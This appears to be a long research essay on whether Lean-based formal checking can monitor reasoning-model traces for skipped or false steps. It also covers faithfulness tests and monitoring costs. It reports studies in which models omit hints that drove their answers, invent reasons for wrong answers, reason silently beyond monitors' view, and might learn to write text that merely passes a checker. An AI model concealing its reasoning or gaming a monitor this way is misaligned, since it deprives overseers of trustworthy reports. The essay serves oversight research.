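The best argument for formal checking is that others can inspect and repeat it. A Lean proof comes with an exact statement, and anyone can rerun the file and get the same result. A refutation can come with a counterexample that a person can check by hand. A language model's approval offers nothing comparable, and even Sun's detailed notes depend on the model's judgment that each argument is complete.

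But someone still has to check the formal statement. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that Safe verifies proofs of theorems written by a language model, but nothing checks whether those theorems cover every case. Suppose Version C listed only the remainders 0 to 3, and the formalizer stated a theorem about those four. Lean would accept the proof. An overseer could find the missing case by reading the theorem, but not from Lean's verdict alone.

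Informal graders can read a proof in any field, including those Mathlib doesn't cover, and can follow a standard written for a particular reader. Petrov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 rules much like those that human graders used for the Open Proof Corpus. These rules let a proof use well-known theorems, including any with a Wikipedia article. Barkallah's team has a separate model apply a description of how strict the verdict should be, whereas Lean has no setting for strictness.

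Language model judges often pass solutions from which a computation has been deleted, so a grader looking for skipped steps should have to point to where the trace carries out each computation it mentions.

### A grader that chooses and a checker that tests

The two approaches can be combined so that each does what it is better at. A grader first reads the whole trace and marks suspicious steps, labeling each as possibly false or possibly missing work. A formalizer then translates only the marked steps, and a prover tries to prove or refute each one. Safe instead checks most steps formally and multiplies its formal score by a reward model's score, which gives a small gain.

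When there are fewer steps to translate, more effort can go into each. HERMES, the system from Ospanov and colleagues, already lets the user set how many times the formalizer may try. The system described in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) has a language model compare the Lean statement with the original, runs a numerical check on the statement, and, once there is a proof, tests whether the proof is vacuous. Any substantive mismatch prevents automatic acceptance.

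The final report should depend on the grader's reason as well as on Lean's result:

| Grader's objection | Result in Lean | What the overseer should see |
|---|---|---|
| The claim looks false | Proved | No flag, if the translation is accurate |
| The claim looks false | Refuted | A false step, with the counterexample |
| Work is missing | Proved | A skipped step with a true claim (Version A) |
| Work is missing | Refuted | A skipped step with a false claim (Version B) |
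| Either | Undecided | A step for a person to review |

A proof in Lean must never cancel an objection that work is missing.

None of the systems described here works in quite this way, so the accuracy of this approach is unknown. Its recall can't exceed the grader's, because a step the grader misses never reaches Lean. If the grader performed as well as Barkallah's method did on the refereed proofs, then for every 100 real errors it would flag 66 and raise about 20 false alarms. A perfect formal checker could remove the false alarms, but the other 34 errors would never reach it.

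A designer could raise recall by telling the grader to flag any claim it doubts even slightly, since Lean can clear the true ones. This doesn't work for skipped steps, because Lean can't check whether an objection that a step is missing is justified. All of the grader's false alarms about skipped steps would therefore reach the overseer.

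## Does a step that passes the check show that the model did the reasoning?

If a checker makes no mistakes and a trace passes, the overseer knows that the written argument proves the answer, but not that the model used that argument to reach it. The model may have guessed the answer and written the proof afterwards, in which case the argument is valid but not faithful.

### Valid, faithful, both or neither

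Consider a version of the earlier problem that asks for a number: what is the largest integer that divides n⁵ − n for every integer n? The answer is 30, and it can't be larger because n = 2 gives exactly 30. A model's trace could fall into any of four categories:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The model works out that 2, 3 and 5 always divide the expression, answers 30 for that reason, and writes the argument down | The model notices that n = 2, 3 and 4 give 30, 240 and 1020, guesses 30, and writes a sound proof as if it had derived the answer that way |
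| Invalid | The model miscalculates 3⁵ as 234 instead of 243, so n = 3 seems to give 231. It writes that no integer above 3 divides both 30 and 231, and answers 3 | A note in the prompt gives the answer as 60. The model copies it and writes that residue checks show 3, 4 and 5 all divide the expression |

The miscalculation is an honest mistake, and Lean would immediately refute 3⁵ = 234. The guess followed by a proof would pass every check described so far. Mathematicians often work this way, and the theorem is just as certain. Leaving out the guess matters only to an overseer who reads the trace to learn how the model makes decisions. The trace would be faithful if the model wrote that it had first guessed from small cases.

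*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) combines the two properties, calling a model's thinking faithful only if it is both procedurally correct and causally connected to the answer. By that definition, the miscalculation and the copied answer are both unfaithful, although an overseer would respond to them very differently.

### What a pass establishes

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes sufficiency, meaning that the trace contains the information needed for the answer, from necessity, meaning that the model uses the trace to reach the answer. A formal check tests sufficiency but not necessity. It is a strict test because the written argument has to prove the answer, not just contain enough clues to work it out. But if the prover fills in missing work, as `decide` does in Version A, passing the check doesn't show sufficiency.

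*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes a similar point about chains of three expressions, each of which should follow from the one before. When a model writes the correct chain, an observer can't tell whether it reasoned step by step or explained the result afterwards. A stronger test replaces the middle expression with one that doesn't follow from the first. If the model's last expression follows from the replacement, the model is using the written middle expression.

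### Is a missing argument evidence of unfaithfulness?

A flagged step might reveal more than a passed one. If the answer is right but the written argument doesn't establish it, the model probably got the answer some other way, since people and models rarely arrive at a number like 30 by chance. In Version A, the model could have worked through the residues internally, recalled Fermat's little theorem, or assumed that 5 would divide the expression because it did for small n, but none of these appears in the trace.

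But an incomplete account can still be accurate. If the model did work through the five residues internally, "checking residues mod 5 shows" is an accurate summary. People who write "a quick calculation shows" have often done the calculation. An invalid step can also accurately record bad reasoning, as when a model generalizes from two cases and writes that it did. Some of the shortcuts in the Putnam solutions may be like this.

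| How the model got the claim | Is the sentence in Version A accurate? | Is the method reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Worked through the residues internally | Yes, as a summary | Yes, if it made no slip |
| Recalled Fermat's little theorem | No, it names a different method | Yes |
| Extended a pattern from small n | No | No |

How strongly a gap suggests that the model never did the check depends on how often the model would leave the same gap after doing it. In terms of odds:

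odds after seeing the gap = odds before × P(gap if no check) / P(gap if checked)

Suppose the overseer initially thinks the model is as likely to have checked the cases as not, and the model omits them 90% of the time when it hasn't checked them. If it also omits them 60% of the time when it has, seeing the omission raises the probability that it didn't check from 50% to only 60%. If it omits them just 10% of the time after checking, the probability rises to 90%. Telling a model to write out every check should therefore make any remaining gap stronger evidence of a skipped check, provided the model usually follows the instruction.

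If a model can do only short calculations without writing them down, a long gap in its written argument would be good evidence that it recalled or guessed the result, because it couldn't have worked out the missing steps internally.

### Hard problems with no written working

The difficulty of the mathematics problems that models can solve without writing any working has risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute tested this ability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the test managed only problems estimated to take them about 6 minutes. The institute also reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill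 and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

A pupil can check the five residues in Version A in a minute or two, so a current model could easily have checked them internally. Even the argument missing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Putnam solution is only a few lines long. A 2026 model might find it without writing anything, although there is no sign that Claude did so in 2025.

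However, the test measures what models can do when they have to answer without writing out any steps. It doesn't show that they do the same reasoning internally when they are free to write. A model that can check residues without writing out the check may still skip it.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability improves as a base model gets better at predicting text, measured by lower perplexity, and with some changes to model architecture. Developers pursue better text prediction anyway, so the ability will probably keep growing even if nobody aims for it. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, call their measures imperfect proxies for how well overseers can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through traces to become harder as models become more intelligent.

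A skipped step found by formal checking is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the model didn't do the reasoning. It is still a problem for a reader who wants to verify the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test faithfulness directly by changing something and seeing how it affects the answer. One method is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it.

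*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al., 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mention the features of a prompt that influence their answers. One version of the test reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models' answers shifted, but their explanations systematically failed to mention the pattern and often defended the wrong answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

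Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored an answer. Others were statements that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system, along with the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For the group of prompts that included unauthorized access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19% of the time.

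Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because the traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it. (Long traces aren't worse in general. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that they are typically easier to monitor.)

Anthropic also trained Claude to rely more on its reasoning by rewarding right answers to hard mathematics and coding problems. The share of hints it mentioned rose at first but leveled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most setups they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

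In mathematics, a formal checker would catch only some of the cases where a model takes its answer from a hint and then writes a derivation for it. If the hint gives a wrong answer, no valid argument can lead to it, so any trace that appears to derive it must contain a false or unsupported step, which an accurate check would flag. If the hint is right, the model can copy the answer, write a sound proof, and pass.

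Anthropic's questions were multiple choice and easy enough that the models didn't need to write out their reasoning. The researchers suggest that on harder tasks a model may have to write down the reasoning it relies on. This may well be true, but according to the AISI figures, a mathematics problem now has to be much harder than before to make a model do so.

### Cutting or altering the trace

Another method is to edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after every sentence and asked for the answer at that point. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On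 those three sets, the model's answer was usually fixed before it wrote anything.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the trace. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% and let the model continue. The model clearly used the written number, since it calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and it chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

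Another test replaced the trace with rows of dots, which gave the 2023 model extra computation but no text to work from. The extra computation alone didn't improve its accuracy. Larger models were less faithful than smaller ones on most tasks.

Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer is not necessarily unfaithful. It can still correctly describe how the model reached that answer.

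Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, apply the idea to single steps. They slightly change the numbers in a step, ask for the final answer immediately, and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step is

score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

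They call a step "decorative" if its score is very low, and report how many steps score 0.005 or less. In a later revision covering newer models, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on the MATH problems scored this low, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x, writes "Check:", and repeats the calculation. Changing the numbers in the check makes almost no difference.

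A low score for a self-check is hard to interpret, because a check that succeeds shouldn't change the answer. The model may also recognize an altered number as a slip and ignore it. The version with altered earlier steps is more informative, because it keeps the original, correct check after the wrong work. A model that uses the check should recover the right answer, but in one of the paper's examples the model ignores it and gives the wrong answer.

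Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid editing the text. They restart the model 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, let it finish each solution, and count how often it reaches its original answer. The difference between the two rates is the step's advantage:

advantage = P(same answer, restarting after the step) − P(same answer, restarting before it)

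In one geometry solution, two remarks about a possible error read almost the same, but only one affected the answer. It led the model to a sign error in a coordinate and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. In solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking switched off, only 1.8% of steps changed the final answer's probability by more than 0.1.

A step can have an advantage of zero and still be necessary to the argument. A strong model would answer 30 from almost any point in Version C, so the five cases would have no measurable advantage even if the model relied on them each time. For the same reason, some of the paper's results are weaker evidence of silent reasoning than they seem. With thinking switched on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions were likely to succeed at every point from the first step on, up from 24% without it. Du and colleagues describe such problems as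 effectively solved before the response begins. But the model writes out new reasoning after every restart, so the figures show that it reliably finds the answer but don't show that it had the answer in advance.

### An experiment that joins the two methods

A formal checker can find steps that the written argument doesn't support, and these causal tests can find steps that affect the answer. Nobody appears to have published a study that uses one method to choose steps for the other. Such a study would show whether the steps a checker flags influenced the model's answer.

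The researchers would need a model with open weights, since they have to restart it partway through a trace and read its confidence. They should choose problems it solves about half the time, because on easy problems almost no step has a measurable effect. The prompt should tell the model to write out every check. A formalizer would translate each trace, writing `sorry` where the trace shows no work, and the researchers would lock that file before a prover worked on a copy. Human experts would then decide which gaps are acceptable omissions, and review some unflagged steps to estimate how many skips the checker missed.

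Each flagged step needs a comparison step that passed the check, does a similar job, and comes at a similar point in the same trace. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to have more influence, so without matching by position, flagged steps might seem important only because they come late.

The researchers could then run four tests on each flagged step, and the first two on its comparison step as well:

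1. Restart the model before and after the step and compare how often it reaches its original answer.
2. Change the claim and ask for the answer. If the trace in Version A claimed that 7 divides the expression instead of 5, a model that relied on the step would answer 42 instead of 30.
3. Ask the model about the missing claim alone, with no written working, to find out whether it could have done the work internally.
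4. Add "The cases are:" after the step and let the model continue. In Version B this would lead it to n = 2, where the remainder on division by 4 is 2, and give it a chance to correct itself.

The researchers need the fourth test because a skipped step leaves little text to edit. They can change the sentence where the model mentions a check, but not calculations it didn't write out.

| Formal check | Changing the step changes the answer | Changing the step has no effect |
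|---|---|---|
| Flagged as skipped | The answer depends on a claim that the trace doesn't support | The model probably had another source for the claim or the answer |
| Passed | The step is sound and the model uses it | The step is sound, but may be redundant or written after the fact |

An overseer would worry most about the top left cell, because the model is relying on something that nobody can inspect. For steps in the top right cell, the third test helps narrow down where the claim came from. If the model can't establish the claim without writing, it is less likely to have worked it out silently and more likely to have guessed.

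To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% at a single step, the researchers would need nearly 400 restarts on each side of it, so 50 would not be enough. Du and colleagues can use 50 restarts per step because they look for lasting changes across the whole trace, but they have to restart at every step, which takes about 25,000 restarts for a 500-step trace. Testing three flagged steps and three comparison steps, with nearly 400 restarts on each side of each step, takes about 4,600.

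One result suggests that the flags may be only weakly related to the causal results. Du and colleagues trained models to predict from the text alone which steps had a large advantage. Among the 0.5% of steps these models ranked highest, 55–60% had a large advantage in solutions with wrong answers, compared with 8–16% in solutions with right answers. A formal checker also works from the text, so its flags may predict influence no better than these models did in correct solutions, where an overseer most needs help.

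The causal tests could also give conflicting results. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which different measures of faithfulness did so on the same data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) discusses another test, which doesn't depend on editing the trace. Researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and see whether its answer changes. For Version A, they could weaken its knowledge of Fermat's little theorem. If the model then stopped claiming that 5 divides n⁵ − n but could still calculate residues, it had probably recalled the theorem and never made the check that the trace mentions.

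## Could formal checking work as a monitor at scale?

To monitor every trace, a developer would need a checker cheap enough to run constantly and accurate enough that reviewers keep reading its flags. Current systems are neither, but cost will probably improve sooner than accuracy.

### Running costs

Safe, the Lean checker from Liu and colleagues, averaged 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts per step with a limit of 16 proof attempts. With a limit of eight, the average number of proof attempts fell to 2.67, and Safe still proved over 80% of the statements. Liu and colleagues estimate that this takes about 4 to 8 times as many model calls as a process reward model. The two settings use 3.7 and 8.0 calls per step, which fits that range if a reward model needs one. (The two averages don't quite fit together. Fewer than 20% of steps remain unproved after eight attempts, so eight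 more should add at most 1.6 attempts per step, not 4.3.)

At the higher rate, a 20-step trace takes about 160 calls. Most of them go to a small prover, and Safe can check the steps in parallel, so a long trace needn't take long to check. ProofFlow uses much more compute. Cabral and colleagues report that its best setting took 31.8 minutes and 94,200 output tokens per proof, or about 10,000 tokens per step, and that only 37.5% of the proofs compiled in full. A faster setting took 8.8 minutes and 22,400 tokens per proof, but only 2.7% compiled.

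These costs should fall quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year on average, and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. If formal checking followed the average rate, a check that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year. At the slower rate, it would cost about 21 cents.

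How fast costs fall also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an analysis in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, a harder set of competition problems. A monitor has to keep up with the newest models, whose mathematics gets harder every year, so its costs may fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark. Cheaper AI also makes the traces cheaper to write. If both costs fall at the same rate, checking a trace will cost as much relative to writing it as it does now.

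A developer can avoid most of the running cost by using Lean only to produce training data. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs that paired each English sentence with a Lean step. The models didn't see Lean's output, so they couldn't repair their mistakes. The researchers used another model call to filter out failures that came only from Lean's syntax. If a step had one of the remaining failures, they labeled its sentence and every later one incorrect. This gave them 152,005 labeled steps without human annotation, which they used to train a 4-billion-parameter model that reads only the English.

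The trained model labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, up from 48.2% before training. It did less well on olympiad proofs graded by people, where its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad proofs) was 66.4%. Four commercial models given only instructions scored 80.7% to 85.4%, and guessing would score 50%. The method probably also has the same blind spot as Lean, since it would label the sentence about residues in Version A "correct" if the model paired it with `decide`.

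### Most flags would be false alarms

Suppose that models skip 2% of steps, that the checker catches 80% of the skipped steps, and that it flags 12% of the sound ones. In 1,000 steps there are 20 skipped steps, and the checker catches 16. It also flags about 118 of the 980 sound steps. Only 16 of the 134 flags, or 12%, are right. (It is a coincidence that this equals the false-alarm rate.)

The 12% false-alarm rate comes from the best provers' results on textbook steps in *ProofGap*, and the other two figures are assumptions. The 80% is probably generous, because a strong prover can fill many gaps itself. In general, if b is the share of steps that are skipped, r the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of sound steps that it flags, then

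share of flags that are right = br / [br + (1 − b)f]

| Steps skipped (b) | Skips caught (r) | Sound steps flagged (f) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 12% | 12% |
| 2% | 100% | 12% | 15% |
| 2% | 80% | 4% | 29% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 62% |
| 10% | 80% | 12% | 43% |
| 0.2% | 80% | 12% | 1.3% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching every skipped step, which makes little difference. The last row shows that if models improve and skip fewer steps while the checker stays the same, almost every flag is a false alarm.

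A developer with 50,000 traces a day, each 20 steps long, would get about 134,000 flags a day. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 2,200 hours.

*LeanSide*, the system that checks students' proofs in a linear algebra course, has a lower false-alarm rate. Among the steps it translated accurately, it flagged 40 of 1,020 correct steps (4%) and missed only one incorrect step. Even so, 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs had a false alarm. About 70% of its flags on the accurately translated steps were right, largely because the students got roughly one step in ten wrong. If only 2% of the steps had been wrong, about a third of the flags would have been right.

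LeanSide also had an advantage over a general monitor because it covered 14 known questions and its developers gave the prover a library of small lemmas for the expected solutions. They tested the library on full-credit exam answers. Many of the remaining false alarms came from students who used an unusual strategy or didn't state the dimensions of a matrix.

Without this kind of preparation, formal tools can flag a large share of steps. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that formal tools disproved 39.3% of the steps in reasoning that reached a correct answer and 52.4% in reasoning that didn't. They take the first figure as evidence that models often reach correct answers through bad logic. This does happen, but bad translations probably account for many of the disproved steps. Before filtering their data further, Lafuente-Mercado and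 colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 47 proofs that their pipeline had labeled incorrect, and it found no error in 20.

### Uses for a noisy monitor

At these rates, a monitor can't sort traces into good and bad by whether they draw a flag. If false alarms are independent, a sound 20-step trace has only an 8% chance of drawing none. Reviewers could instead start with the traces that have the most flags, but this ranking would be weak. A sound trace would average 2.4 flags, and a trace with one skipped step 3.1. If a reviewer compared one of each, chosen at random, the trace with the skipped step would rank higher only about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

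The trained verifier in *LeanPRM* also did only slightly better than random choice when selecting among 16 olympiad proofs. It picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% at random.

A better ranking would sort flags by the reason they were raised. Refuted claims could come first, because counterexamples are quick to check. Checks that the trace mentions but doesn't contain could come next. Steps that the prover failed to prove could come last, because they are the most likely to be false alarms.

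A developer may also care less about any one trace than about whether a new model skips more steps than the last. For this, the monitor doesn't need to identify which flags are right. If q is the share of all steps that it flags, then

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

At the rates above, the checker would flag 13.4% of all steps from a model that skips 2% of its steps, and 14.7% from one that skips 4%. A sample of 10,000 steps from each model would usually be enough to detect that difference, although clustered flags would require a larger sample. Sampling also takes much less computation than checking every trace, since 10,000 steps is only 500 traces of this length.

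However, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. A rise in f from 12% to 13.4% would look exactly like a doubling of skipped steps. A new model that writes more tersely or chooses different methods could easily cause a change of that size, as could a different mix of topics. People would therefore have to review a random sample of flagged and unflagged steps from each model and recalculate the rates. Comparing models on the same problems would at least keep the topics constant.

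The most promising option is to check only computations and case checks that are reported as done in the trace. If the work is missing for 20% of these, 63% of flags would be correct even if the other rates stay the same. The false-alarm rate might also fall, because the check is mainly for whether the work appears in the trace.

Formal tools have a more specific job here than in a general checker. Given "checking residues mod 5 shows 5 divides it too", a program can work out that the check needs the cases 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, then look for each one in the trace. It would find none in Version A. If Version C listed only four remainders, the program would report the missing one, and Lean could check the arithmetic in the others. Nobody appears to have tested a monitor that checks only the work announced in a trace. It would miss steps omitted without any mention in the trace, such as the case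 Euclid left out of his proposition about crossing lines.

### Which traces can a monitor check?

Liu and colleagues consider Lean well suited to number theory and algebra but less so to geometry and combinatorics. Only 873 of the 30,809 statements in their dataset concern geometry. The prover proved 72.3% of those, compared with 82.1% of the number theory statements.

Even Theo, which can write definitions that Mathlib lacks, has trouble with proofs about algorithms. For example, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalized one paper's theorem that six averages determine a mixture of two bell curves, but not the fast algorithm the paper is known for, which learns the mixture from data. A monitor should report such material as unchecked. If it counted unchecked steps as passes, a model would seem to reason better in geometry than in algebra just because Lean can check less geometry.

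Traces also contain abandoned ideas and corrections. A model might write "4 divides it too. Wait, n = 2 gives 30, so that's wrong." A checker that tests every sentence separately would flag the first claim even though the model corrected it. If the checker kept that claim as a fact, the claim would contradict the correction, and any later step could pass because anything can be proved from a contradiction. The checker has to recognize the retraction and remove the claim along with anything derived from it. The labels in *LeanPRM* are unsuitable for training a checker to do this, because they mark every step after the first error as incorrect, including a successful correction.

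A checker can avoid some of this work by starting from the answer. The PROOF-R1 system (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, 2026) follows the stated dependencies backward from the final answer and separates the steps that support it from abandoned branches. This works because the model must list the facts each step uses. Ordinary traces don't include these lists, so another model would have to infer them.

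LeanSide provides some evidence that a formal checker can handle untidy writing, since 81 of the 137 student proofs were wrong or incomplete. It first separates sentences that make a new claim from those that introduce notation, state a plan or repeat a known fact. It missed one incorrect step, which it mistook for a repeated fact and so didn't check. However, the proofs averaged about eight steps, while a reasoning model can write hundreds.

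Most reasoning outside mathematics is also harder to check because, unlike a proof, it doesn't start from agreed definitions and premises. A model that writes "the test probably failed because of an old cache file" is guessing about the world. Lean could check that the conclusion follows from a list of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true or how probable the explanation is. PROOF-R1 works on logic problems in ordinary language, but each problem comes with its premises already written in formal logic.

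Some parts of this reasoning can be checked exactly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest test suites for code and simulators for science. If a model writes that it ran the tests, a monitor can compare that claim with the command log. This is like checking a trace for the five cases a model announced, and it doesn't need a proof assistant.

### Training a model on the flags

Developers could use the flags for training as well as monitoring. Liu and colleagues suggest that Safe could serve as a reward model, though they expect the amount of computation it needs to be an obstacle. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues propose the same use for their verifier, which needs much less computation.

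One hope is that models would learn to write fuller proofs. PROOF-R1 is the closest test of this. It requires each step to name its premises, its conclusion and a single rule of logic. A badly formed step earns 0, and a well-formed step whose conclusion doesn't follow earns 0.1. If the conclusion does follow, the step earns 0.3 if it misapplies its rule or makes no real progress, and 1 if it passes every check. A valid step that combines several rules should therefore earn 0.3, so the reward discourages skipping steps as well as making false claims. Zhang and colleagues report that this training made four models' answers more accurate on three benchmarks, and that the trained models' reasoning passed formal checks more often than reasoning produced by competing methods.

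Without the progress condition, a model could collect rewards for trivial steps. Lean does not limit each step to one rule, so a reward based only on whether a claim can be proved would give Version A the full reward.

Cao and colleagues also found large gains from combining formal checks with training. A model trained to use formal tools while reasoning solved 243 of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 163 for one trained on ordinary reasoning. But this isn't evidence about rewarding clean traces. Their later reinforcement learning stage mainly rewards a correct final answer, with penalties for bad formatting, too many tool calls and excessive length. The length penalty could even encourage skipped steps, since models asked to be concise tend to leave out critical ones.

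Less hopefully, models could learn to write text that merely passes the check. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained models so that a small added network could read a program's verdict from the internal representation of an explanation. In a coding task, the match with the verdict reached 98.6%. The explanations were fluent and made correct claims in the required format, but their prose described unrelated algorithms. This is only indirect evidence, because the training didn't reward models for avoiding flags. It shows, however, that an explanation can satisfy a formal check and still misdescribe what it is meant to explain.

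The more likely outcome probably depends on what is easiest for the model. For Version A, it could write out five short cases, or delete the words "checking residues mod 5 shows" and just state the claim. Either would satisfy a monitor that looks only for announced checks. When the missing work is long or the model can't do it, deleting the announcement is much easier. To prevent this, a reward would also have to penalize unsupported claims, which again requires deciding which omissions are acceptable.

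False alarms would also affect training, because at the rates in the worked example, 88% of the penalties would fall on sound steps. The model would mostly learn to avoid whatever confuses the formalizer or the prover. Some of the resulting habits would be useful, such as stating the dimensions of a matrix, but others would not, such as avoiding an unusual but valid method. In about 13% of their revisions, LeanSide's users made similar small adaptations, resubmitting the same proof or adding detail to help the system follow it.

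Once developers have trained a model on a checker's flags, a low flag rate is weaker evidence that the model's reasoning is complete, because the training selected for a low rate. Developers would need a separate check that they never use as a reward, such as human review of a random sample.

### Asking for a Lean proof instead

An overseer who only needs to know that a theorem is true could ignore the trace and ask the model for a Lean proof. People would then have to check only the formal statement, and the model could keep trying until Lean accepts a proof.

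Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compared the cost of several provers on PutnamBench, where the formal statements are already available. Some of the costs are their estimates, based on prices in April 2026:

| System | Problems proved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 of 672 | Under $1 |
| Hilbert | 462 of 672 | About $39 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 of 672 | About $168 |
| Aleph, with a $1,400 limit | 668 of 672 | $68 |
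| Theo | 32 of 32 in a random sample | About $29 at list prices, or $5 by subscription |

These prices are too high to check every homework question but reasonable for a result that someone plans to rely on, and they should fall. The same approach has worked for some research papers, though at a much higher cost.

The formal statement can still be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that automated checks of about 10,000 problems in widely used Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 warnings about possible defects. To stop the model from changing the statement during the proof, Theo accepts a proof only if its statement matches the original character for character. If the model doesn't produce a proof, the overseer can't tell whether the theorem is false.

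A Lean proof doesn't help judge the trace. To prove that 30 divides n⁵ − n, a model could have Lean check all 30 possible remainders, without factoring anything or considering 5 separately. It could submit that proof with Version A, or even with Version B, which contains a false claim about 4. The proof also wouldn't show how the model reached the answer, especially if the model did some of its reasoning without writing it down.

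A developer could ask the model for both a Lean proof and a readable trace. If the monitor flagged a step, the reviewer would already know that the theorem was true and would only have to decide whether the trace left out or misreported the model's work.
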